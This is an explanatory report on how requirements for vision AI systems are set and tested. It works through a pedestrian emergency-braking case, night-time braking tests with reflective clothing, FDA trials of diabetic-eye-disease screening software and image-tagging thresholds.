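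When SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of a "safety cage", rejects images that differ too much from the training data. If the object passes both checks and a test of physical plausibility, the car brakes at full power.

The researchers first identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. A driver has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking.

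They then wrote a single requirement for the whole system, that SMIRK shall brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" addresses missed pedestrians, and the "only if" addresses ghost braking. The researchers split this into two requirements for the recognition software. The software must identify a pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

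The last requirements are numeric limits that depend on distance. Within 80 metres, the software must identify 93% of pedestrians, make at most one false detection per 1,000 images, and locate each pedestrian to within 50 cm. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7%. Another limit covers sequences of five frames, since each pedestrian appears in more than one frame.

The 80 metres fit the four-second rule fairly well, since a car at SMIRK's maximum speed of 70 km/h travels 78 metres in four seconds. But if the pedestrian is running towards the car at 15 km/h, the fastest pace the system is designed for, the two are 94 metres apart four seconds before the collision, so the limits do not cover the first 14 metres of that approach.

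The weakest step in the reasoning is from the hazards to the percentages. The 93% comes from an example in AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning, and the researchers checked that SMIRK could work with that figure. Earlier research inspired the limits on misses and false detections. None of the numbers comes from an estimate of how many crashes would be acceptable, as in the tunnel calculation, or from what a driver could see, as in the method of Hu and colleagues. The limits do reflect the hazard ratings in one way, since the limit on false detections is far stricter than the limit on misses.

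### Which limits SMIRK met

All the images came from the simulator, which showed a straight country road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The researchers used eight human figures, each in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and five simple shapes such as cones and cubes. A separate team ran the final test on 208,884 images showing a woman in business clothes, a child, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which the developers had used in training.

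| Limit | Recognition network alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% identified within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% (not met) | 0.015% |
| At most 3% of five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The first row understates performance, because the researchers divided by all images, including several thousand without a pedestrian.)

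SMIRK easily met the position limit, with a largest error of 12.8 cm. The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections, although the developers had chosen its decision threshold to meet that limit on their own data. Adding the safety cage brought false detections within the limit. Within 80 metres, the cage removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed frames.

Whether SMIRK meets the fourth limit depends on which version of the requirement applies. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, but the researchers use a limit of 3% in the results. The observed 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

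The averages also don't show that SMIRK exceeded the 7% miss limit for one of the three people. The researchers looked separately at the child, whom they considered the hardest case, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. The child and the woman together account for fewer than 340 of the 2,927 misses at that distance. The road worker accounts for the rest, so SMIRK missed him in 8 to 9% of frames. Nearly all of these misses come from the safety cage, which the developers had trained on people in casual and business clothes. It seems to have treated the worker as an anomaly, although one of SMIRK's robustness requirements is to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

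Braking would have been the right response to some of the detections that the test counted as false. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true one with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. For a distant child who covers only a few pixels, the network often drew a box of the wrong size, so the detection counted as false.

### From one frame to several

A miss rate of 7% sounds alarming for an emergency brake, but the camera takes many pictures during an approach. If the software misses a pedestrian in a share *q* of frames and each frame is independent, the chance that it misses the same pedestrian in *k* frames in a row is

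*qᵏ*

With *q* = 7% and five frames, which is half a second for SMIRK, this is 0.07⁵, or about 1 in 600,000.

This calculation is wrong if one miss makes the next more likely. Successive frames show the same person, in the same clothes, against nearly the same background. Suppose that after a missed frame, the chance of missing the next one is *r*. The chance of five misses in a row is then

*q* × *r*⁴

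If *r* is 90%, this is 0.07 × 0.9⁴ = 4.6%, or about 1 in 22. The miss rate per frame is still 7%, but the risk of missing the pedestrian for half a second is about 27,000 times as high.

SMIRK's results show that its misses do cluster. With the safety cage, it missed a pedestrian in about 2% of the frames that contained one within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, the share of five-frame sequences with two or more misses would be

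1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ − 5*q*(1 − *q*)⁴ ≈ 0.4%

The observed share was 2.3%, about six times as high. Part of the reason may be that the safety cage is designed to keep rejecting an object once it has rejected it, whatever later frames show. This rule is meant to prevent ghost braking, but it can turn one wrong rejection into a missed pedestrian.

A faster camera would not solve the problem either. Doubling the frame rate would square the already tiny probability in the first formula, but in reality consecutive frames would be even more alike. It is safer to measure the share of whole approaches in which the software recognised the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop.

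### Reflective clothing in the dark

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) shows how such repeated misses can happen. The researchers tested three 2023 SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen in darkness. Earlier research found that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night.

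Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. The researchers tested the cars with no street lighting, at 10 lux and at 20 lux, the level that US highway authorities recommend for crosswalks. They dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in black with a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, an arrangement that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. The table gives the average speed reduction before impact with low beams on. A reduction of 100% means that the car avoided the mannequin.

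| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% without street lighting, some reduction with it | 30% without lighting, 31% at 10 lux, 84% at 20 lux | 100% |
| White | Some reduction with street lighting | About 34% at all levels | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 53% without lighting, 58% at 10 lux, 62% at 20 lux | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one trial |

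Over all 167 trials, including a few with high beams, the Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. Under good street lighting, the Mazda lost most of its speed before reaching a mannequin in plain black clothes, but it did not slow down when the mannequin wore reflective strips, which make a person easier for drivers to see.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have processed the strips as separate pieces rather than as a human shape. If so, the clothing would cause a miss in every frame, and checking more frames would not help. The strips also make it harder to set the severity of a test. A scale based on what people can see would rank reflective strips among the easiest conditions, and a tester looking for the hardest case would probably choose black clothes.

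The study covered only three models, with at most three runs in each condition, and the researchers did no statistical tests. The strips were also on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright fluorescent material, which might preserve the human outline. AAA's tests partly address this last limitation because they used the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, so real workwear can cause the same failure in at least some cars.

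Standard tests would not reveal this weakness because they use standard mannequins. Kidd and Spivey warn that the specifications may even encourage manufacturers to design their software narrowly around the mannequin. They recommend that testing organisations vary the clothing. This recommendation seems clearly right, and following it would take little effort compared with building a new test track or waiting for rain. The Subaru's results show that 2023 technology could already handle most of these conditions.

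### Covering combinations of conditions

Adding reflective clothing to a test closes one gap, but many others remain, and conditions can occur together. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, by researchers at York and two other British universities, proposes a systematic way to deal with faults and disturbances that affect the camera.

The method has three stages. Engineers first list the factors that can degrade the picture, starting from an existing list of 30. These fall into five groups: differences between individual cameras, ageing, wear and misuse, the environment, and interference from the rest of the car. Engineers exclude factors that only drop or delay frames, because these don't change the content of each picture. They then give each factor a few states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or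 bad enough to impair detection.

In the second stage, they combine the states within each group and remove combinations that make no sense. In the example, the five groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations. In the third stage, each combination becomes a set of conditions attached to a performance requirement. One such requirement might be that, with a slightly scratched lens (row 3 of the table for wear and misuse), the software must identify all pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres from it.

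The advantage is that every requirement specifies where it applies, and a reviewer can see which combinations nobody has tested. But the number of situations can still become very large. The five tables have only 252 rows in total, but a scratched lens and low light are in different tables, and drivers will certainly encounter both at once. Combining the rows of all five tables in every possible way would produce about 80 million situations. Removing impossible combinations helps little, since in the example it only shortens one table from 144 rows to 108. The researchers leave the choice of the most critical situations to future work.

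Pairwise testing would be one practical alternative to testing every combination. Engineers choose situations so that each state of one factor occurs at least once with each state of every other factor. For about 20 factors with two or three states each, a few dozen situations would be enough. These tests would catch a failure that occurs when a scratch and low light are combined, but could miss one that also requires a hot sensor.

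Borg and colleagues used this technique to reduce 2,430 possible scenarios for SMIRK to 25. These 25 cannot cover every pair of settings, although they report that they do, because six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. For example, the road worker never walks straight towards the car or straight away from it. Anyone who uses pairwise testing as evidence should have a program check the final list for missing pairs.

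The York method also depends on the initial list of factors. The example's environmental factors are low light, extreme temperature and too much or too little light on the sensor, but not rain or fog. Clothing is also missing, because it is a property of the pedestrian and not a fault of the camera. The method would have missed the problem with reflective strips unless someone added a second table for the appearance of pedestrians. The proposal includes no experiment, so it is unclear whether using the tables would reveal more failures than testing the same number of randomly chosen situations.

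### Testing the car or testing the software

Regulators have good reasons to test the whole car. A pedestrian's safety depends on whether the car stops, and a manufacturer should be free to achieve this with better cameras, radar or brakes. Testing the whole car can also reveal faults that no test of the recognition software could find. In SMIRK's 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, the system recognised the person at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of the scenarios. In one of these collisions, the car was travelling at 16 m/s and the pedestrian was 20 metres ahead, running towards it. The car had barely slowed down by the time of impact. Full braking should have removed most of its speed, so the cause was probably something other than recognition.

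The main weakness of such tests is the small number of runs. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 runs without a collision to show that a car hits fewer than 1% of pedestrians in a given condition. Kidd and Spivey made 167 runs in total, for three cars and 26 conditions. Tests of the software can use hundreds of thousands of images, which is enough to expose problems with particular groups of people. SMIRK stopped for the road worker in all four scenarios that included him, and only the image test showed how often the safety cage rejected him.

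But image tests have their own problems. Counting errors by frame overstates the danger of isolated misses and understates the danger of long runs of misses. The overlap rule for boxes also penalises some detections that would have led the car to brake correctly. Simulated images contain only what someone has programmed, as Borg and colleagues note of their own scenes, so their software encountered very few of the objects that it might mistake for a pedestrian on a real road.

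The law should therefore continue to set its pass mark for the whole car, but testers should vary the mannequin's clothing and not announce the choice in advance. The manufacturer needs a separate requirement for the recognition software, based on the stopping distance, particularly if it buys the software from a supplier who has no control over the brakes. For example, the software might have to recognise the pedestrian before the car is 26 metres away in at least 99% of approaches at 60 km/h. This requirement should apply separately to each combination of clothing and lighting. Proving that the software meets it for ten combinations would take about 3,000 independent approaches without a failure. This is too many for a test track, but a manufacturer could collect them from recorded drives and simulation, then repeat a small sample with real cars to check that the results agree.

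## Automated screening for diabetic eye disease

Software that screens photographs of the eye, unlike an emergency braking system, can reject a bad image and prompt the operator to take another. This prevents some errors but leaves some patients without a result, so requirements for such software have to limit rejections as well as errors. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a doctor's review, after a trial with pass marks set in advance.

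Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), more than 24,000 Americans lose their sight to it each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx designed its AI diagnostic system, IDx-DR, for primary care practices. A staff member takes two pictures of each eye and sends them to a server, which reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, or that the pictures are not good enough to tell.

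Three measures describe how well this works:

Sensitivity = people with the disease whom the system flags ÷ all people with the disease who get a result

Specificity = people without the disease whom the system clears ÷ all people without it who get a result

Imageability = people who get a result ÷ all people photographed

Sensitivity is the medical name for recall. The first two measures exclude patients whose images the system rejected, so neither is very informative without the third.

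### The IDx-DR trial

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites in the US. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. IDx-DR checked each set of pictures within seconds for focus, exposure, colour and the area covered. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and could try three more times.

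Certified photographers then took pictures with a different camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and scanned the retina to measure its thickness, so that there was a correct diagnosis to compare against. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing IDx-DR's results. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

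| | Planned level | Level the trial had to rule out | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |
| Imageability | 80% | – | 96.1% (94.6–97.3%) |

The 80% figure comes from a separate test plan for the camera operators. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces this plan as part of the FDA's decision summary. The researchers adjusted the specificity, which was 89.5% before adjustment, because they had deliberately recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes.

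Abràmoff and colleagues report that IDx-DR exceeded the 85% level for sensitivity, but only the estimate did. The trial counted as a success if it ruled out a sensitivity of 75% or less. Since the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, the trial is good evidence that sensitivity is above about 82% and weaker evidence that it is above 85%. To demonstrate a sensitivity above 85% with the 198 diseased participants who got a result, IDx-DR would have had to flag about 90% of them. The specificity result is well above both levels.

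The planned levels reflected regulatory requirements and the number of participants IDx expected to recruit. Like the limits for face verification, they were not based on an estimate of the harm from a missed case. They compare well with existing practice. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. IDx-DR was most sensitive to sight-threatening disease, where a miss would matter most. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed such disease, although with so few people the true rate could be as low as 86%.

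The FDA's decision also relied on repeat screening, because the disease usually progresses slowly and a later test may catch what an earlier one missed. If misses were independent, a miss rate of 12.8% would fall to 1.6% after two tests. But when IDx had 24 people photographed ten times each, by three operators using two cameras of the same model, 23 of them got the same result every time, so repeating the test a week later would probably miss most of the same people. Repeating it a year later should help more, mainly because the disease will be easier to see by then.

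An almost identical version of the software had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory image set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten percentage points to the wider photographs used to establish the correct diagnoses, the novice operators and the less selective choice of patients. If IDx had submitted only the laboratory result, the FDA would have greatly overestimated the system's performance in a doctor's practice.

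### Patients without a result

IDx-DR rejected the pictures of 33 people whom the Wisconsin centre could grade, and ten of these people had the disease. Whether these ten count as missed depends on their follow-up care. Under the product's label, doctors should retest such patients immediately or refer them to an eye specialist.

| What happens to the 33 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
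| Left out of the calculation | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| All see a specialist | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
| None sees a specialist | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |

(The FDA's summary gives the number of rejected patients as 33 in one place and 38 in another, which makes little difference here.)

With so few rejections, even the worst outcome would lower sensitivity by only about four percentage points. Another 40 participants lacked a complete grading from Wisconsin. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the 75% it had to exceed.

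But the missing results were spread unevenly. Of the 73 people the researchers could not analyse for either reason, 48% had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the others. Black participants made up 47% of these 73 people and 28% of the rest. The researchers reported no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of those two shares gives a p-value of about 0.001. More than half of the 73 lacked a Wisconsin grading, so this difference does not show that IDx-DR rejected Black patients' pictures more often. It is still a good reason to report imageability by group, as well as sensitivity and specificity.

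### The special controls

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new class of device with its own conditions, called special controls. These are now in section 886.1100 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 886.1100), which the eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* gives in full. Like the EU AI Act, which treats such devices as high-risk, the regulation contains no numeric minimum. It specifies what the maker must measure and document:

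- Cameras: the maker must describe how the camera hardware affects performance, set minimum specifications for it, and measure how much results vary with the camera and the user.
- Operators: the maker must provide training in taking good pictures and test how that training affects performance.
- Clinical testing: the test must take place under the expected conditions of use and give confidence intervals. If it uses several samples from one patient, the analysis may not treat them as independent without justification.
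- Software changes: a protocol must define how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
- Labelling: the label must warn about anything that affects picture quality and summarise the trial's results, patients and setting.

IDx-DR is labeled for use with only one camera model, the Topcon NW400. This restriction makes the trial's results far more relevant to a buyer than results from a test on pictures from unknown cameras.

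The regulation also requires predictive values, which depend on how common the target is, as does the share of police alerts that are correct. In the trial, where about a quarter of the participants had the disease, 73% of the people IDx-DR flagged had it. In a practice where only 10% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would lower that share to about 51%, and the practice could easily conclude that the software had got worse.

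Leaving out a numeric minimum gives the FDA some discretion to clear systems that miss a pre-defined performance goal. AEYE-DS, a rival system, narrowly missed its own specificity goal for two pictures per eye, but the FDA still cleared it in 2022. According to the summary by Innolitics, the FDA did so because the system's high sensitivity meant it would not miss patients with the disease. It is defensible to treat a missed case as a worse error than a false alarm.

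### Google's software in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy had problems with picture quality. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's software could give a result in under ten minutes, and its accuracy in the laboratory was above 90%.

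For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the software. They describe a conflict between the image quality the model required and what clinics with limited resources could produce. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures came out blurred or had dark areas. Slow internet connections caused further delays. MIT Technology Review quotes a nurse who said the clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

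At first, the study required every patient with an ungradable picture to see an ophthalmologist. For some people this meant a day off work and a long journey, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study for this reason. Google then changed the procedure. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began reviewing the rejected pictures alongside the patient's medical records to decide whether a visit was necessary. This reduced the burden of each rejection without changing the model.

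The 21% rejection rate in Thailand is a share of images, while the 4% rate in the IDx-DR trial is a share of patients. If a clinic takes one picture of each eye and 21% of pictures fail, between 21% and 42% of patients will have at least one bad picture. The trial's 4% also includes only patients who were still rejected after up to six attempts and eye drops. About 35% of participants needed more than one attempt. Much of the difference may therefore come from the time available for each patient, because a nurse with a full waiting room has little time for retakes.

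*A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* presents the Thai deployment as a "no-go" case that reduced the quality of care. This seems too harsh, because the deployment was a supervised study in which specialists checked the software's readings, and Google found the problem by observing the clinics. The criticism would be fair if Google had sold the software based on its laboratory accuracy alone.

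In a later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% (95% confidence interval 87.1–95.0%) and a specificity of 95.4% (94.1–96.7%). The specialists who checked its readings had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity. Other retina specialists judged the accuracy of both, settling disagreements among themselves.

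A model can read good pictures better than a specialist even when a clinic struggles to produce them, so these figures do not show that the problem of unusable pictures had been solved. The study's 31.5% referral rate combines referrals for disease, ungradable pictures and poor eyesight. The study also excluded people whose eyes the clinic could not photograph at all.

### When ungradable patients count as missed

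In a hypothetical example, 100 of the people a clinic screens have diabetic eye disease, and the software rejects the pictures of 20 of them. Its sensitivity on the pictures it accepts is 95%, so it flags 76 of the other 80 people and misses four. If none of the 20 people whose pictures were rejected sees a specialist, the clinic finds 76% of cases rather than 95%.

In general, if *s* is the sensitivity on accepted pictures, *u* is the share of diseased patients without a usable picture, and *a* is the share of those patients who go on to see a specialist, then

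share of disease found = *s* × (1 − *u*) + *a* × *u*

If half of the 20 attend, the clinic finds 86%. The result is worse if people with the disease are harder to photograph, perhaps because they also have cataracts. If 30 of the 100 are rejected and get no follow-up, the clinic finds 67%.

The formula also shows that a system can meet both separate minimums and still miss much of the disease. Suppose a system only just met the planned levels for IDx-DR, 85% sensitivity and 80% imageability, and rejected patients never saw a specialist. It would find 68% of the disease if it rejected people with and without the disease equally often, but only about 60% if it rejected 30% of those with the disease. A better requirement would set a minimum for the formula's result, with *a* measured at the clinics themselves.

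Whether a provider should loosen its quality check depends on the same follow-up rate. Suppose the provider changes the software to accept half of the rejected pictures, and its sensitivity on these poorer pictures is 70%. Of the ten additional diseased patients who get a result, it flags seven. The reported sensitivity falls from 95% to 92% (83 of the 90 diseased patients who get a result), but if no rejected patients are followed up, the clinic finds 83 cases instead of 76. If every rejected patient sees a specialist, the same change reduces the total from 96 cases to 93. A strict quality check is therefore safest where specialists are easy to reach, but automated screening is usually most needed where they are hard to reach.

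### Other cameras and other patients

Good results with one camera and one group of patients may not carry over to others. Poor image quality is one obstacle. In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022), which covers eight types of camera, 20.9% of 19,408 images were ungradable. Performance can also fall even when the product stays the same. *The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software* (2021) cites a primary care study of a device whose original results matched those of IDx-DR. In that study, its sensitivity was only 79.4%, though its specificity rose to 93.8%.

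The maker of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, ran a new trial when it moved to a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes the trial, which took place at eight US primary care sites in 2023. The handheld camera takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. These changes could easily hide small signs of disease, so the old trial would have been poor evidence for how well the system works with the new camera.

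*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total. The research team includes staff of the company that makes AEYE-DS. The larger number of patients matters because the main analysis behind the 2022 clearance included only 57 people with the disease. By the rule of three, even a system that detected all 57 could still miss about 5% of people with the disease.

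A third system, EyeArt, had a sensitivity of 95.5% when the FDA cleared it in 2020, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), and researchers later evaluated it on 30,000 consecutive patients at three British screening centres. These results do not establish that EyeArt is better than IDx-DR, because the two makers' trials involved different patients. The figures would be comparable only if the patients, the cameras, the rules for rejecting pictures and the standard for the right answer were all alike.

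Comparing products directly requires testing them all on the same images. Eyes On Eyecare's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026) reports that England's screening programme produces over 12 million retinal images a year, and that researchers have used it to test a platform that compares several systems. This is more useful to a health service choosing a product than another trial by a single maker. Such a platform should also report how many patients each system rejects, because otherwise the system that rejects the hardest images will tend to look the most accurate.

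### Changing the software within agreed limits

The special controls require a protocol for deciding when a software change needs a new application to the FDA, and updates to IDx-DR have gone through such applications. For version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in June 2022, the company ran the software again on pictures from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives a sensitivity of 87.7% (82.2–92.0%) and a specificity of 90.1% (87.4–92.3%), almost the same as before. This is reasonable evidence that the update did not make the software much less accurate. But reusing the pictures does not test how it performs at newer clinics or on newer patients, and a company that tested many versions on them would gradually fit its software to those 819 people.

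A predetermined change control plan lets a maker agree on future changes with the FDA in advance. The plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Akin Gump, *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then introduce the changes it covers without a new application for each one, though some changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

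For a provider whose software rejects too many dark pictures, a plan might look like this:

- Change: retrain the quality check to accept darker pictures from the camera already on the label.
- Method: run the old and new versions on pictures from clinics that the developers have never used, including rejected pictures, with specialists establishing the right answers.
- Limits: the new version must find at least as much of the disease among all patients photographed, and its specificity may fall by no more than two percentage points.
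- Effects: dark areas can hide small bleeds, so the provider will check a sample of newly accepted pictures every month and restore the old version if misses rise.

A new camera or a second disease would fall outside this plan. The provider should also make the first limit include patients whose pictures are rejected. A limit that covered only sensitivity on accepted pictures would block the change in the worked example, even though that change led to seven more cases being found.

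Collecting enough evidence to enforce such narrow limits is difficult. Estimating a sensitivity of 87% to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1,100 people with the disease. If a quarter of patients have it, as in the IDx-DR trial, a study needs about 4,500 patients, five times as many as that trial enrolled. Running both versions on the same pictures reduces the number considerably, because only the patients on whom they disagree affect the comparison.

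Most makers of AI-enabled devices have not used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that a research letter on devices from 2023 to 2025 called this a "missed opportunity" to improve performance. Makers may be deterred by the cost of gathering the evidence, and may find it hard to predict which changes they will want.

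A plan also needs data from daily use. The rejection rate is the easiest figure to collect because nobody has to know the correct diagnosis. If rejections at one clinic rise from 4% to 20%, the provider can check for a dirty lens, a bright window or a new operator before changing the model. An eye specialist quoted by MDedge similarly said that photographers in a programme at Temple University in the US needed continued monitoring as well as initial training. Missed disease is harder to count, since patients whom the software clears usually go home without a second opinion. The provider could pay specialists to read a random sample of those patients' pictures.

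## Setting and meeting a requirement for a commercial image-tagging service

Unlike software that screens for eye disease, a service that tags holiday photographs does not need a regulator's approval before sale. No law or standard sets a pass mark for it either, so the provider has to choose its own. This is difficult because customers use the same tags for very different purposes.

### One service, two thresholds

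Microsoft's Image Analysis chooses from thousands of possible tags and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Microsoft lists version 4.0 as the latest, but some features, such as detecting adult content and recognising brands, exist only in version 3.2. A customer that needs both versions should test each separately.

In its transparency note for the service, Microsoft contrasts two uses. The developer of a photo-sharing app that tags uploads for search might prefer high precision, because a wrong tag puts the wrong picture in the results. An insurer that processes claims might prefer high recall to avoid missing relevant information, and have a human reviewer flag the wrong tags.

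Suppose that 500 of 10,000 pictures show broken glass, and that the service performs as follows (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Correct tags | Wrong tags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 350 | 18 | 95% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 475 | 475 | 50% | 95% |

At a threshold of 0.4, half the app's search results for broken glass would be wrong, but at 0.8 the insurer would miss 150 of the 500 pictures that show it. The lower threshold suits the insurer, whose reviewer then checks 950 pictures instead of 10,000. But the reviewer can only remove wrong tags, so the 25 pictures that the service still misses will go unnoticed unless someone also looks at untagged pictures.

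The note recommends no threshold for either use. Microsoft's *Overview* generally recommends a threshold of 0.4 for captions in version 3.2, but adds that the right level depends on the images and the use. Microsoft tells customers to have people label a representative sample of their own images and to adjust the threshold until the balance of precision and recall meets their needs.

This is good advice, but the sample should include enough dark and blurred pictures to examine separately. The note describes a confidence score as a measure of a prediction's accuracy, but calibration can fail in poor light, and a threshold of 0.8 may then remove correct tags or keep wrong ones.

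The two uses should also have different robustness requirements. The app needs a minimum recall as well as a minimum precision, because a service could meet a precision requirement alone by returning almost no tags for dark pictures. The insurer needs a minimum recall and a limit on how many wrong tags its reviewer has to check.

Microsoft warns in its note that resolution, lighting and contrast can affect accuracy. It tests its models on pictures of widely varying quality but gives no scores in the note, so customers have to measure the effect themselves. They should also define their metrics in the contract, because the same term can have different meanings. For custom models, Microsoft uses "average precision" for the share of reported labels that are correct, whereas the draft European standard uses it for a summary over many thresholds.

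### Grouping uses by what the picture shows

A provider with hundreds of customers cannot write a requirement for each. NIST's *VQiPS* (2016), a US guide to video quality for public safety agencies, suggests grouping uses into classes with similar needs. For example, reading licence plates and watching for wildfires share many minimum video requirements, though they look unrelated.

Five questions determine the class, according to PSCR's *Guide to Defining Video Quality Requirements*, an earlier version from a US public safety research programme:

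- Does someone need the video live or later?
- How much detail must they recognise?
- How much of the frame does the target fill?
- How much movement is there?
- How good is the light?

A provider could classify tagging uses in the same way:

| Use | When | Detail needed | Target size | Movement | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching pet photographs | Later | Kind of animal | Large | High | Often dim |
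| Sorting indoor sports pictures | Later | Kind of sport | Large | High | Often dim |
| Finding hail damage in claims | Later | Small dents | Small | Low | Daylight |
| Checking a returned rental car | At once | Small scratches | Small | Low | Varies |

The pet and sports services could share a test that uses blurry and poorly lit images. The two car services need a test that uses images with small targets, but only the rental company can easily ask for another picture while the customer is still there.

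The question about movement also helps the provider choose which kind of blur to simulate. According to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *VQiPS Motion*, movement can come from the target, the background or the camera. A shaking camera blurs the whole picture, but a running dog may blur only itself. A provider that simulates only camera shake could therefore miss a weakness that matters to pet owners.

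The guidance warns against specifying too much as well as too little. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *VQiPS Discrimination Level* notes that not every video system has to be able to identify a person. PSCR recommends that agencies with several uses find the most restrictive class overall. This works for picture quality, since a camera good enough for the hardest use is good enough for the others, but not for thresholds, because a threshold high enough for photo search would make the insurer miss too much.

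The classes also don't account for the consequences of a mistake. Two uses with identical pictures can need different pass marks, so the provider needs another way to grade the uses.

### Grading uses by harm

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) publishes a voluntary guideline that grades uses by the harm an error could cause. The current fourth edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), is available only in Japanese. It was still the latest edition in May 2026, according to the AIST course notice *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026). AIST's web page, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, lists the English translation as forthcoming, so English readers have to use the third edition, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023).

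The third edition assigns a safety level according to the expected damage and whether a person can prevent it. These are three of its five rows for economic damage:

| Expected damage | Unavoidable | Avoidable through human oversight | A person always checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerable | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Minor loss of profit | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The safety level determines what evidence the provider needs of "stability", AIST's term for behaving as expected on inputs outside the dataset. AIST's fourth edition sets these minimum levels:

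| Safety level | Stability level | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | Record the methods used to improve stability and how well the model tolerates noise |
| 0.2 | 2 | Record how well the model resists adversarial examples |
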